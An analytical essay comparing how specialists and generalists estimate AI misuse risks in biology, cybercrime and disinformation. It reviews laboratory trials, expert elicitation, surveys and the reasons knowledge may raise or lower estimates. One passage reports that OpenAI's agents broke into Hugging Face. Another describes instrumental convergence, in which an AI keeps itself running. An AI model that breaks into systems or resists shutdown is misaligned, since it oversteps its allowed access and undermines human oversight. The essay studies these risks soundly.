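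AI has also kept improving on written tests. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that this OpenAI model outperformed every model SecureBio had previously tested on three of its four knowledge tests. According to the news site Forkast, Anthropic has acknowledged that its model Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift. Neither the test results nor Anthropic's reported statement measures how novices perform in a laboratory, and the 2025 trial is a good reason not to use test scores as a substitute.

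No one seems to have repeated the trial with newer models by November 2026, although Active Site plans to run more trials. Reflection, the company behind the Beam model, is in the early stages of its own laboratory trials. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, it has finished only a small study in which novices wrote a plan for recreating a virus with help from either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. The difference between the two groups' scores wasn't statistically significant, and one person earned about 85% of the Kimi group's combined score, so a trial this small can reveal little about a typical user.

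Results for complete novices may not apply to people with some training. A 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, suggests that people with basic university-level biology could benefit more because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. Righetti wants trials with experts too, but expects them to be much harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

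If newer models do help novices substantially, the superforecasters' 16% forecast may look premature rather than simply wrong. The virologists' 30% forecast for people without AI would still be wrong, because better models can't change what novices achieve without them.

After seeing the results, the forecasters predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a repeat in 2026, and 11% in 2030. In a group of 77, 7% is about five people, one more than in 2025, so researchers could hardly tell from a trial of the same size whether the 2026 prediction was right. They would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even a rise from 8% to 16%, the benefit that superforecasters originally expected.

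## Does the pattern hold for cyberattacks, disinformation and other misuse?

Outside biology, few studies have asked specialists and non-specialists the same question about AI misuse, and the evidence is mixed. Security specialists and superforecasters seem to agree roughly about AI-assisted cyberattacks, while some of the best-known misinformation researchers think other people worry too much about AI. A Delphi study asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks, but it can't show whether specialists worry more about risks in their own fields, because panellists judged the severity only of risks they said they knew about.

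### From hacking tests to risk estimates

Cyberattacks happen every day, so security experts have far more experience to draw on than anyone has with deliberate epidemics. Standard tests also measure how well AI systems can hack, but it is hard to work out from the scores how AI will affect the damage that criminals cause.

Murray and colleagues asked security experts to take that step for one of their nine models of AI-assisted attacks. The scenario was a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company, in which criminals lock the victim's files and demand payment. They approached 43 people, and nine agreed to take part.

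The experts worked from two tests. Cybench has 40 competition-style hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay outsiders to find them. Murray and colleagues ranked the tasks by difficulty and chose five from each test. For each chosen task, the experts imagined an AI system that could solve it and all easier ones. They then estimated how many criminal groups would attack with that system's help, how often they would attack, how likely they would be to succeed at each stage, and how much each successful attack would cost the victim.

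In a hypothetical example, criminals without AI succeed at some stage 10% of the time. An expert might raise this to 12% for an AI that can solve only the easiest task and to 25% for one that can solve them all. In the full exercise, each expert had to give about 50 estimates in each of two rounds. For each estimate, they also gave a lowest and a highest plausible value and their confidence that the truth lay between them. Superforecasters, who were generalists, led a discussion of the answers between the rounds but gave no estimates of their own.

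All these estimates start from an uncertain baseline risk. Criminals don't report how often they fail, and many victims keep quiet to protect their reputations. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* examines 27 estimates of the cost of cybercrime and notes that security companies may have inflated many of the best-known figures for commercial reasons. An outsider who takes the baseline from the industry and adds a personal guess about AI therefore still relies partly on insiders.

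### How far did the nine experts disagree?

The experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, as the imagined AI became more capable. Their disagreement about probabilities was much smaller and stayed about the same. The growing disagreement about quantities is a problem for AI developers, who most need estimates for systems more capable than today's.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts expressed more uncertainty when they disagreed with the group. An expert whose answer is far from everyone else's has a reason to be less sure of it, and so to give a wider range. For each expert, the researchers calculated the correlation between the width of the ranges and the distance of the best guesses from the group average. A correlation of 1 would mean that the expert's ranges always widened as the guesses got further from the average, and 0 would mean that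 there was no relationship.

The scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. Some experts gave wider ranges when they disagreed with their colleagues, but at least one was about as confident when no one else agreed as when everyone did. A narrow range from one of these experts is therefore weak evidence that other experts would give a similar answer.

However, a low score doesn't prove overconfidence, because the nine may not have had the same information. Someone who has investigated many ransomware cases may be right to stay confident while others disagree. A high score doesn't show good calibration either, since all nine could be close together and wrong.

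A few answers look like mistakes. One expert's estimate for criminals with AI was only a third of the baseline figure without it. Another expert gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability, from the easiest task to the hardest. Such mistakes are understandable in a long exercise, but with only nine people, a single one can noticeably change an average.

### Can language models stand in for the experts?

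The other eight models needed thousands more estimates, which would have taken human experts months. Murray and colleagues instead gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five imaginary security experts and asked it to answer as each one. They compared its answers with the human experts' on the ransomware scenario.

The language model's probabilities were on average within 6% of the humans', and at most 15% away. Its estimates of quantities were often much lower, by as much as 70%. These differences multiply, so if the model's figures for the number of attackers, the attempts each makes and the damage per success are each half the humans', its estimate of total harm is an eighth of theirs. In the actual comparison, the human experts expected a much larger increase in total risk from AI than the model did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

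Nobody knows which estimates were closer to the truth, because no one has measured how much AI increases ransomware damage. The five simulated experts agreed with one another more than the real ones did, possibly only because one model generated all five sets of estimates. They also sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI, which makes little sense because the more capable system could do everything the other could. The human experts' estimates of total risk rose steadily with capability, but these experts had seen all the tasks together, which may have encouraged them to keep their answers in order.

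In the espionage scenario, the combined estimates implied that the AI systems of late 2025 had made attacks less harmful. This was probably an artefact. For example, suppose the baseline is a 90% chance of 10 attackers and a 10% chance of 100, an average of 19. If the language model's estimate is "about 10", with a narrow range, the average falls by almost half, even though the most likely number has hardly changed. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

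Other researchers have tested language models as panellists. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models' ratings of future scenarios correlated only moderately with people's and had a positive bias. So it isn't safe to assume that language models always give lower numbers than people, or to correct their numbers by a fixed amount.

These results are of little use for comparing insiders and outsiders. A language model playing a security expert has learned from what experts write but has never worked on a case, so it is neither an insider nor an ordinary outsider. A better test would be to ask superforecasters, or AI researchers with no security background, the same 50 questions.

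### What do security practitioners worry about?

The most direct comparison so far comes from a comment in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*. In it, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that superforecasters and domain experts "tend to be relatively aligned" on the risks AI adds in biology and cybersecurity. The Institute had not yet published its cybersecurity research, so readers couldn't check what it had asked, whom it had asked or how close the answers were. The claim is plausible, since the two groups also gave similar forecasts for moderately large epidemics in 2025, but the comment is weak evidence for it.

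Several surveys in 2026 asked security practitioners about AI without asking outsiders the same questions. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 people, 87% of whom work or have worked for the US government. Asked to rank advanced AI's threats to national security, 72% put misuse by adversaries in their top three. Automated disinformation came next, with 51%, followed by security weaknesses in AI systems and the gradual handover of human decisions to AI, with 39% each.

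People who defend companies have different priorities. *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* (Markovic, 2026) reports on a survey by the publisher O'Reilly in which security teams worried more about employees leaking data through AI tools than about AI-assisted phishing and other attacks. Both groups are security experts, but one focuses on hostile states and the other on colleagues who paste confidential documents into chatbots. A survey of "security experts" could therefore find that they are worried about AI misuse or that they are not, depending on which group it sampled.

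Rankings also don't measure how large people think a risk is. A security manager might rank leaks first and still consider AI-assisted attacks more dangerous than an AI researcher does. In a World Economic Forum survey, 94% of respondents expected AI to be the biggest driver of change in cybersecurity in 2026. That figure doesn't measure how dangerous they think attacks will be either, because AI also changes how companies defend themselves.

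Many practitioners are hopeful about defence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports the answers of 42 people who completed extra cybersecurity questions in the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. 88% expected AI to bring significant or transformational gains for defenders, and 81% thought all the defensive capabilities in the survey were very likely to improve. But respondents also expected attackers to benefit first, so the same people could sound pessimistic about the next year and optimistic about the next decade.

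The models by Murray and colleagues describe in detail how attackers might use AI but leave out any response from defenders. They also assume that attackers can get around an AI company's safeguards. Both choices tend to raise the estimated risk. An expert who thinks defenders will adapt quickly could accept everything else in the models and still expect much less damage.

The timing of the national-security survey probably affected its results. In an interview in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Tkeshelashvili pointed out that the survey opened on 30 April 2026, just after the launch of Claude Mythos, a powerful model that Anthropic chose not to release widely. It closed on 15 July, shortly before news emerged that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.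 Differences between these respondents and outsiders who answered a few months earlier or later could therefore come from the news rather than from expertise.

### What do AI experts expect from cybercrime?

AI specialists have made cybercrime forecasts that will be much easier to check. In a survey in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them to predict the losses that victims report to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The table gives their median forecasts under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at intellectual and physical work.

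| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The experts expected rapid progress to raise losses in 2031 by about half. Many thought AI would mainly help criminals deceive people, for example with deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or speech) and personalised messages. Those who predicted high losses argued that attackers have the advantage because old computer systems and human habits are slow to change.

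These forecasts are less alarming than they look. Reported losses were $10.3 billion in 2022 and had doubled by 2025, growing about 27% a year. At that rate, they would exceed $85 billion in 2031. Even in the rapid-progress scenario, where AI becomes as good as the best human workers, the experts' median is lower than that and implies growth of about 22% a year. They did, however, give a one-in-four chance that losses in that scenario would reach $93 billion or more.

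The experts may have good reasons to expect slower growth. Reported losses depend partly on how many victims complain, and no crime can double every three years forever. But the experts specialize in AI and may know little about how fraud spreads or how banks stop it. A forecast from fraud investigators for the same years would show whether they expect the recent trend to continue. The FBI publishes new figures every year, so researchers could soon compare the two groups' accuracy, which they can't do with forecasts of epidemics that haven't happened.

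### Are fears about AI disinformation overblown?

Disinformation is false information that people spread on purpose, while misinformation includes honest mistakes. Some leading experts on how people encounter false news doubt that AI will make the problem much worse. In 2023 Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about generative AI, which produces text, images and video, were overblown.

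Simon and his colleagues answered three common worries. One is that AI will flood the internet with false stories because it makes them so easy to produce. They replied that the internet already contains far more falsehoods than anyone reads, and that a small minority of people, who often go looking for them, do most of the reading. Demand therefore limits the spread of false stories more than supply does.

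Another worry is that AI will make fakes more convincing. They pointed out that photo-editing software has long made realistic fakes possible, yet people who spread falsehoods often don't bother with them, because a real picture with a false caption works well enough. The remaining worry is that AI will tailor messages to each reader. They replied that studies of targeted political advertising have found limited effects, and that a tailored message still has to reach its target and get their attention.

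Each reply concerns a later step in the chain from intent to harm. An AI researcher can see that a model writes a plausible false article in seconds, but somebody also has to read it, believe it and act differently as a result. Simon and his colleagues think outsiders underestimate how hard it is to change anyone's mind. The virologists in the laboratory trial made a similar mistake, although they were insiders, when they underestimated how hard novices would find the practical work.

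Other specialists disagree. In 2024 the psychologists Ullrich Ecker, Jon Roozenbeek and several colleagues published a comment in *Nature* titled *Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think*. It covers misinformation in general, but it bears on AI too, because anyone who thinks misinformation is already a serious problem has more reason to worry about a tool that adds to it.

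Part of the disagreement is about what counts as harm. If only a small minority reads most false stories, the average voter may hardly be affected, but that minority can still threaten election officials or refuse vaccines in numbers large enough to start an outbreak. Even if they accept the same figures on who reads what, someone who measures harm by changes in average opinion will be less worried than someone who looks at the most committed believers.

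Evidence from the 2024 elections gives the doubters some support. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI use in elections around the world that year and found that about half involved no intent to deceive. They also concluded that people could have made most of the deceptive examples cheaply without AI. But their sample couldn't include fakes that nobody noticed, and AI systems have improved a great deal since then.

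In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with AI chatbots. Some training methods made a model as much as 51% more persuasive, while tailoring its arguments to the individual mattered much less. Simon and his colleagues therefore seem to have been right about personalisation. But an AI that can hold a conversation may persuade people better than the static articles and pictures that most earlier research covered, which weakens another part of the reassuring argument.

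The methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. But the participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics as part of a study. Whether people would spend that long with a propagandist's chatbot in ordinary life again depends on demand.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found that national-security practitioners have a slightly different worry. Among AI-assisted influence operations, the practitioners gave the highest rank to AI systems that run and adapt whole campaigns faster than anyone can respond. That speed could matter a lot, unless Simon and his colleagues are right about demand, in which case a faster campaign will mostly produce more messages that nobody reads. Nobody seems to have surveyed both groups on that question, so their apparent disagreement may come partly from having answered different questions.

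### A Delphi study of 24 risks

A study with many kinds of expert could in principle compare their judgments directly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a Delphi study that ran from September to November 2025. The study recruited 272 people in 37 countries who worked on AI risk and had at least two years' experience in a relevant job or three substantial publications. From a list of 24 risks, participants marked those on which they considered themselves experts, and rated severity only for those. Eighty-four claimed expertise on cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, and 96 on disinformation, surveillance and influence.

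For each risk, panellists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses. On average, the panellists gave cyberattacks and weapons a 21% chance (95% confidence interval: 15% to 27.5%) of reaching that level if governments and companies took no further measures against AI risks. The average fell to 12% if they took practical, cost-effective measures.

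The 21% is far higher than biology experts' forecasts of epidemic risk, but the two can't be compared, because its category includes military robots, biological weapons and computer viruses, and a cyberattack that costs $100 billion counts as much as a million deaths. The 21% is also an average, which a few very high answers can raise, and Saeri and colleagues report that panellists differed sharply over how likely catastrophic outcomes were.

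The financial scale may have caused further confusion. "Severe" losses stopped at $10 billion and "catastrophic" ones began at $100 billion, so a panellist who expected $50 billion had no category to choose. Answers would also depend on whether panellists imagined one disaster or added up losses over the whole period. Five years of cybercrime losses at the level reported to the FBI in 2025 would already total about $105 billion, although AI would account for only part of that.

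Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may have "particularly heightened levels of concern" about their own fields. Their study can't test this, because nobody rated the severity of risks outside the fields they had claimed. The published 21% chance of catastrophe from cyberattacks and weapons comes only from the 84 panellists who answered. That figure would be the same whether the other 188 would have said 10%, which would make the 84 unusually worried, or 30%, which would make them unusually calm.

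Panellists gave false or misleading information a 12.8% chance of catastrophic harm, well below the figure for cyberattacks and weapons. The gap could mean that the danger is smaller or that the people who study it are less easily alarmed, and comparing the two risks doesn't show which. The false-information category covers AI systems that mislead people by accident. Deliberate disinformation was a separate risk, and it was not among the five that panellists rated most severe.

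The panellists also claimed expertise generously, in more than eight of the 24 fields on average. An AI policy researcher could reasonably claim to know about weapons risks without having worked with viruses or broken into a computer network. Even a perfect comparison within this panel would therefore describe people who study AI risks, not practising virologists or hackers.

### What could the study's data still show?

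In one question, Saeri and colleagues asked every panellist to choose the three risks that most concerned them from all 24. If panellists had chosen at random, each risk would have appeared in 12.5% of the answers.

| Risk | Share who put it in their top three |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 26.8% |
| Concentration of power | 23.5% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 22.1% |
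| Loss of a shared sense of reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.6% |

Two kinds of deliberate misuse are therefore among the panel's top three concerns, but these totals combine insiders and outsiders. About 31% of the panel claimed expertise on cyberattacks and weapons. If the share was the same among those who answered this question, the 26.8% could mean that insiders and outsiders chose it equally often, or that 45% of insiders and 19% of everyone else did.

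Excessive reliance on AI ranked eighth among the panel's concerns but only twentieth for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside a person's own field may come to mind more easily. If so, outsiders would worry about overreliance more than insiders do. Or panellists may have cared about harms that the severity scale barely covers, such as weaker friendships or a loss of independence.

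Saeri and colleagues have made their data public. If the files link each person's top three concerns to the fields they claimed, an analyst could calculate how often insiders and outsiders chose each risk. This would be a fair comparison, which most studies lack, because both groups answered the same question at the same time. The analyst could also check whether any difference remains among people of the same gender, region and type of employer.

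Comparisons for single risks would be fairly weak. With 84 insiders and 188 outsiders for cyberattacks and weapons, the analysis would need a gap of about 16 percentage points to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and a larger one if some people skipped the question. Combining all 24 risks would make it easier to detect a general tendency to worry about one's own field. The severity ratings could also show whether people who claimed only a few fields gave higher estimates than people who claimed many.

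Even a clear result wouldn't show how probable people thought any of the risks were, because choosing three only ranks them. It also couldn't separate what people learned in a field from the worries that led them to enter it. The researchers would learn more by also asking each panellist in the next study to rate the severity of two or three randomly chosen risks outside their own fields.

### Where are insiders more worried, and where less?

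The worst biological disasters are still the clearest case of greater worry among specialists, who gave much higher estimates than superforecasters. The two groups mostly agreed about smaller epidemics. Cybersecurity specialists and superforecasters may also mostly agree, but only if the Forecasting Research Institute's unpublished results support its chief executive's description of them.

Disinformation is the most likely example of a field where experts worry less than outsiders. Simon, Altay and Mercier, who study it, think the fears are exaggerated, while people who work in national security rank it second among the threats from AI. But a few prominent scholars don't represent a whole field, and some of their colleagues openly disagree. Surveying misinformation researchers, superforecasters and the public with the same questions could show which view is more common among the researchers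 and whether it differs from outsiders' views.

There is no such comparison for fraud, because Brauner and colleagues asked AI researchers and the public about criminal use of AI but did not ask fraud investigators. There is also none for autonomous weapons or AI-assisted surveillance, which Saeri and colleagues combined with other risks in broader categories.

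## Why would knowledge of a field raise or lower an estimate?

Knowing a field can raise or lower an estimate of misuse risk, and no study has yet separated the effect of the knowledge from the effect of who chooses to acquire it. A biosecurity researcher may expect more epidemics than a superforecaster because she knows something he doesn't, because she was already worried when she chose her career, or because thinking about attacks all day makes them easy to imagine. Several explanations can apply to the same person, and some raise the estimate while others lower it, so two groups with similar median estimates may have reached them in different ways.

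### Worried people may choose to study the danger

Suppose two groups of ten students take the same course on epidemics and learn the same things. In each group, the students' estimates of the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic are 0.01%, 0.02%, 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%, with a median of 0.3%. Nobody in one group goes into biosecurity. In the other group, the five most worried students do, and none of them changes their estimate.

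A researcher who later surveys these five specialists will get a median of 1%, more than three times the median of the group that stayed out of the field, even though the specialists know nothing that the others don't. If the researcher instead compares them with their five classmates who chose other careers, whose median is 0.05%, the specialists' median is 20 times as high.

Self-selection raises estimates in fields that people enter because they worry about the danger, but it could lower them elsewhere. Someone frightened of viruses probably won't apply for a job growing them. Self-selection alone could therefore make biosecurity analysts more worried than the public and laboratory virologists less worried.

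Some indirect evidence supports this. In the 2022 tournament, many of the experts had links to effective altruism, and they gave high estimates even for dangers outside their own fields. Sjoeberg (1998), in *Risk Perception*, reviewed research on how experts and the public see nuclear waste and concluded that attitudes and moral values play a crucial role. Values can also affect which job a person wants.

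A more extreme example comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), a survey of people who came to a Harvard talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, the median attendee put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, at about 50%. AI researchers gave a median of 5% on a similar question in a 2023 survey. The Harvard question included the assumption that AI companies would face little outside interference, which probably raised the answers, but much of the difference must come from who chooses to attend such a talk.

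Researchers could test for selection by surveying students before they specialise and again several years later. If the future specialists were already more worried than other students, training can't be the whole explanation. The later survey would have to include people who had left the field, since the least worried may be the most likely to leave.

### Do AI researchers worry more when they know more about safety?

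Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for a link between knowledge and concern among 111 AI experts. Most were academics, and about one in ten worked on AI safety. He asked how well they knew several ideas from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew it only by name.

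Experts who knew more about AI safety tended to worry more. Those more familiar with instrumental convergence were somewhat less likely to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI (correlation −0.23). Field also asked about scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people. Among experts who knew the idea, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

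Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research. That is possible, but people already worried about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, so their concern may have come first. The correlation of −0.23 is also weak, since it means familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

A person's job could also produce the correlation. On a scale where 5 means strong agreement, safety researchers' average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. These averages imply a correlation of roughly −0.4 between being a safety researcher and holding that opinion. If being a safety researcher also has a correlation of 0.5 with knowing about instrumental convergence, which seems plausible, the job alone would produce a correlation of −0.2 (−0.4 × 0.5) between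 that knowledge and the opinion. The ten or so safety researchers could then account for nearly the whole effect, even if familiarity made no difference among the other hundred people. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme on AI safety, which people presumably apply to because they are already concerned.

Field's survey also included a small experiment, which is better evidence about causes. Each participant read one of four passages, assigned at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not discuss catastrophe. People became slightly more concerned after reading, but the passages had no statistically significant effect. Only 87 people, about 22 per passage, got far enough to be compared, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It also tested only five minutes of reading, which is very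 different from years of study.

The Harvard talk seems to have had a larger effect, at least on newcomers. The 15 attendees who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by an average of 12 percentage points, and none lowered theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. But Kestin and Soares had no control group, Soares was also the speaker, and people who have just heard an hour about extinction may feel some pressure to give a higher number.

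Attendees who already knew the arguments did not arrive with statistically significantly higher estimates, although they should have if learning the arguments makes people more worried. Selection may also explain this, because someone who knows little about AI risk but still comes to a talk with that title is probably unusually worried for a newcomer. Selection can therefore hide a real effect of knowledge as well as imitate one.

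A stronger experiment would offer a long course on AI safety to a few hundred AI researchers, randomly assign half of them to wait a year, and compare the two groups before the second group starts the course. Like both of these studies, it would mostly measure concern about AI systems that act on their own. To measure concern about misuse, it would need a course that covers subjects such as biosecurity and crime.

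### Vivid scenarios

People tend to judge an event as more likely when they can easily imagine it. A biosecurity analyst who has spent years working out how an attack might happen can probably imagine one in much more detail than a generalist can. This should raise specialists' estimates, especially for the disasters they study most.

Professionals seem susceptible to errors of this kind. Wright and colleagues describe a study in which restaurant managers judged why restaurants fail, and the probabilities they gave for separate reasons were inconsistent with the probability they gave for failure from any of those reasons. A threat analyst could make the same mistake if she gave 1% to each of ten ways to start an epidemic, but would have said 3% if asked only about epidemics in general.

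But the biorisk experts in the 2022 tournament showed the reverse pattern, giving higher overall estimates of catastrophe than their forecasts for particular kinds of attack would suggest. In Field's experiment, a passage that told a vivid, emotional story about the near future had no more measurable effect than the other passages. Both results are weak evidence against an effect from years of imagining attacks, but neither rules it out.

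An experiment on generalists could avoid the selection problem. Before making a forecast, half would write a detailed account of a successful attack and half an equally detailed account of a failed one. If vividness matters, the first group should forecast a higher risk, even though nobody has learned anything new.

### The curse of knowledge

Experts may also forget how hard their skills were to learn. In general, people who know something find it difficult to judge what others would think or do without that knowledge. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber tested this in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (1989). They gave 51 business students reports on eight companies from 1980 and asked them to predict each company's earnings for that year. Other students then saw the same reports with the actual earnings included and guessed the first group's average prediction for each company.

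The right approach was to ignore the actual earnings, since the original students hadn't seen them. The researchers measured how far people failed to do so:

*bias = (informed person's guess − uninformed group's prediction) ÷ (actual earnings − uninformed group's prediction)*

For example, if the uninformed students predicted $2.00 a share, the company earned $3.00, and an informed student guessed that they had predicted $2.40, the bias would be 0.4. A bias of 0 would mean that the informed student had ignored the extra information, and a bias of 1 would mean that the student had assumed everyone else had it too.

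On average, people's guesses were biased towards the actual earnings, even though they earned a dollar for each guess within 10% of the right answer. Thirteen of them learned the right answer after every guess but did no better than the 19 who didn't, though they had little time to improve with only eight companies. Trading helped more than this feedback, reducing the bias by about half when informed students bought and sold assets whose value depended on the original predictions.

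Forgetting what it is like to be a beginner differs slightly from failing to ignore a number, and a study by the researcher Pamela Hinds is a closer example. She asked people how long a beginner would need to learn simple tasks on a mobile phone, such as saving a voicemail message. According to a blog post by the training company OpenSesame, the more expert people were, the more they underestimated the time. The virologists who expected 30% of novices to complete the laboratory tasks without AI may have made the same mistake.

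The curse of knowledge should make specialists overestimate what untrained attackers can do. But this doesn't necessarily lead them to expect AI to make a bigger difference, as the virologists' forecasts showed. The curse of knowledge also can't explain high estimates for attacks by trained scientists, whose abilities a virologist should be able to judge well.

If this explanation is right, prediction errors should grow with seniority. A researcher could ask first-year doctoral students, recent graduates and professors in the same laboratories to predict how novices will do in the next trial. The professors should overestimate the novices most, and the first-year students, who still remember their own failed cell cultures, should predict most accurately.

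### Practical difficulty and failed attempts

Working in a laboratory might lower a person's estimate of what an attacker could achieve, because it teaches them how often experiments fail. Scientists mostly publish experiments that worked, so an outsider who reads their papers sees few of the failures. Practitioners also know how much depends on tacit knowledge, the skills people learn through practice and can't easily write down, and this should lower their estimates too.

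Yet the virologists expected more of the novices than anyone else did. If knowledge of practical difficulty lowered their forecasts, something else raised them by more. How recently a person struggled may also matter. BYU News' *Consumers underpredict their ability to learn new products* describes experiments in which people predicted how fast they would be at an unfamiliar skill, such as a quick way of folding T-shirts. They were too optimistic before trying it, but after a short attempt they became too pessimistic about both their immediate performance and how much they would improve.

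Those people were judging themselves, but if people judge others the same way, risk estimates wouldn't steadily rise or fall with experience. Someone who has never worked in a laboratory might think the work easy, someone with a few weeks' experience might think it nearly impossible, and a professor might also think it easy. A survey that compares only professors with complete outsiders wouldn't show this.

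Researchers could use the records of the 2025 laboratory trial to help separate knowledge of failure from everything else practitioners know. Before the next trial, they could show a random half of the generalist forecasters the novices' notebooks from that trial, including all the failed experiments. If those forecasters expect fewer successes than the other half, knowledge of failure lowers estimates on its own. The next trial's results would show whether it also makes estimates more accurate.

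### Familiarity and a sense of control

People who handle a danger every day without an accident may come to feel in control of it. This is a common explanation for why nuclear scientists worry less about reactors than the public does. The 15 experts in *Rating the Risks* showed no sign of this feeling, but that is too small a sample to be conclusive.

People who feel in control can also act in ways that keep them from discovering they are wrong. Wright and colleagues give the example of a busy waiter who gives poor service to customers he expects to tip badly, then gets bad tips that seem to prove him right. Similarly, a laboratory director who trusts her staff may investigate few incidents, find few problems and become even more confident.

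Control over accidents shouldn't make anyone less worried about a stranger who wants to cause an epidemic. Researchers could therefore ask biosafety staff to estimate the chance of an accidental release and of a theft, at their own laboratory and at a similar one. If most think their own laboratory is safer, a sense of control is probably affecting their answers. If their estimates for attacks by outsiders are also lower than other people's, and by just as much, they must have some other reason.

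### Professional interest

A virologist who tells the public that virology could kill millions may face new restrictions on her work. That gives her a reason to prefer lower estimates, which could lower her own estimate even if she is honest, because people examine unwelcome arguments more critically than welcome ones. Ron Fouchier's very low estimate of the risk from his own influenza research fits this explanation, but he may simply have known his laboratory better than his critics did.

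Other specialists have an incentive to give higher estimates. A biosecurity institute can raise money more easily if people think an attack is likely, and critics of the 2005 Lugar survey made a similar point about arms experts. Professional interest should therefore lower estimates among specialists who would have to follow new rules and raise them among those who get funding to reduce the danger.

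Field's survey gives mixed evidence on whether professional interest shapes the views of AI companies' staff. People in industry agreed slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated, as one would expect if they were protecting their employers' freedom. But they were also the group least likely to agree that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, which doesn't fit that explanation. The survey included fewer than 20 people from industry, so neither difference is strong evidence.

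A proposed law that restricts research on some viruses but not others would provide a better test. Researchers could survey affected and unaffected virologists before and after the announcement. The two groups have similar training, so if only those who stand to lose money lower their estimates of the risk, professional interest is the most likely reason.

### Restricted information

Some specialists know things that outsiders can't, such as intelligence about terrorist groups or details of a dangerous method that scientists chose not to publish. An intelligence analyst may know of plots that never reached the news, which would raise her estimate, or she may know that most of the plotters were incompetent, which would lower it. A superforecaster who works from public sources can't tell whether this information would raise or lower the estimate.

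The curse of knowledge can also raise an estimate. Camerer and colleagues found that people couldn't ignore private information even when doing so would have earned them money. A scientist who knows an unpublished way to make a virus more dangerous may similarly overestimate how easily an attacker would think of it, even though her own knowledge is little evidence of what the attacker knows.

No public study seems to have measured how secret information changes forecasts of misuse. A government could do so by asking officials for forecasts just before and just after their first classified briefing, and publishing only the size and direction of the changes. It would also need to score some of the forecasts for accuracy, because officials with access to secrets can still be wrong.

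### Mechanisms or base rates?

Specialists often estimate a risk by working through the steps that would lead to it, while superforecasters usually begin with how often similar things have happened. Reasoning about mechanisms can reveal a danger that has no precedent, but it can also produce a convincing story about something that will never happen. Fouchier's step-by-step calculation shows that this kind of reasoning doesn't always give higher estimates.

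Small errors compound in such calculations. If an analyst multiplies five probabilities that are each 20% too high, the result is about 2.5 times what it should be. In an earlier study, Wright and colleagues found that forecasts built up from simpler probabilities were no better calibrated than direct guesses.

The most detailed study of this kind of disagreement, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, was an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree. It brought together 11 AI sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, and the organisers found them mainly through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism movement.

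The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks the participants read, argued online and made forecasts. Every two weeks each also had a video call with someone from the other group, and they summarised each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

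| Question | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (first forecast) | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (final forecast) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people at over 95% of economically important mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes at least one of several very bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
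| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

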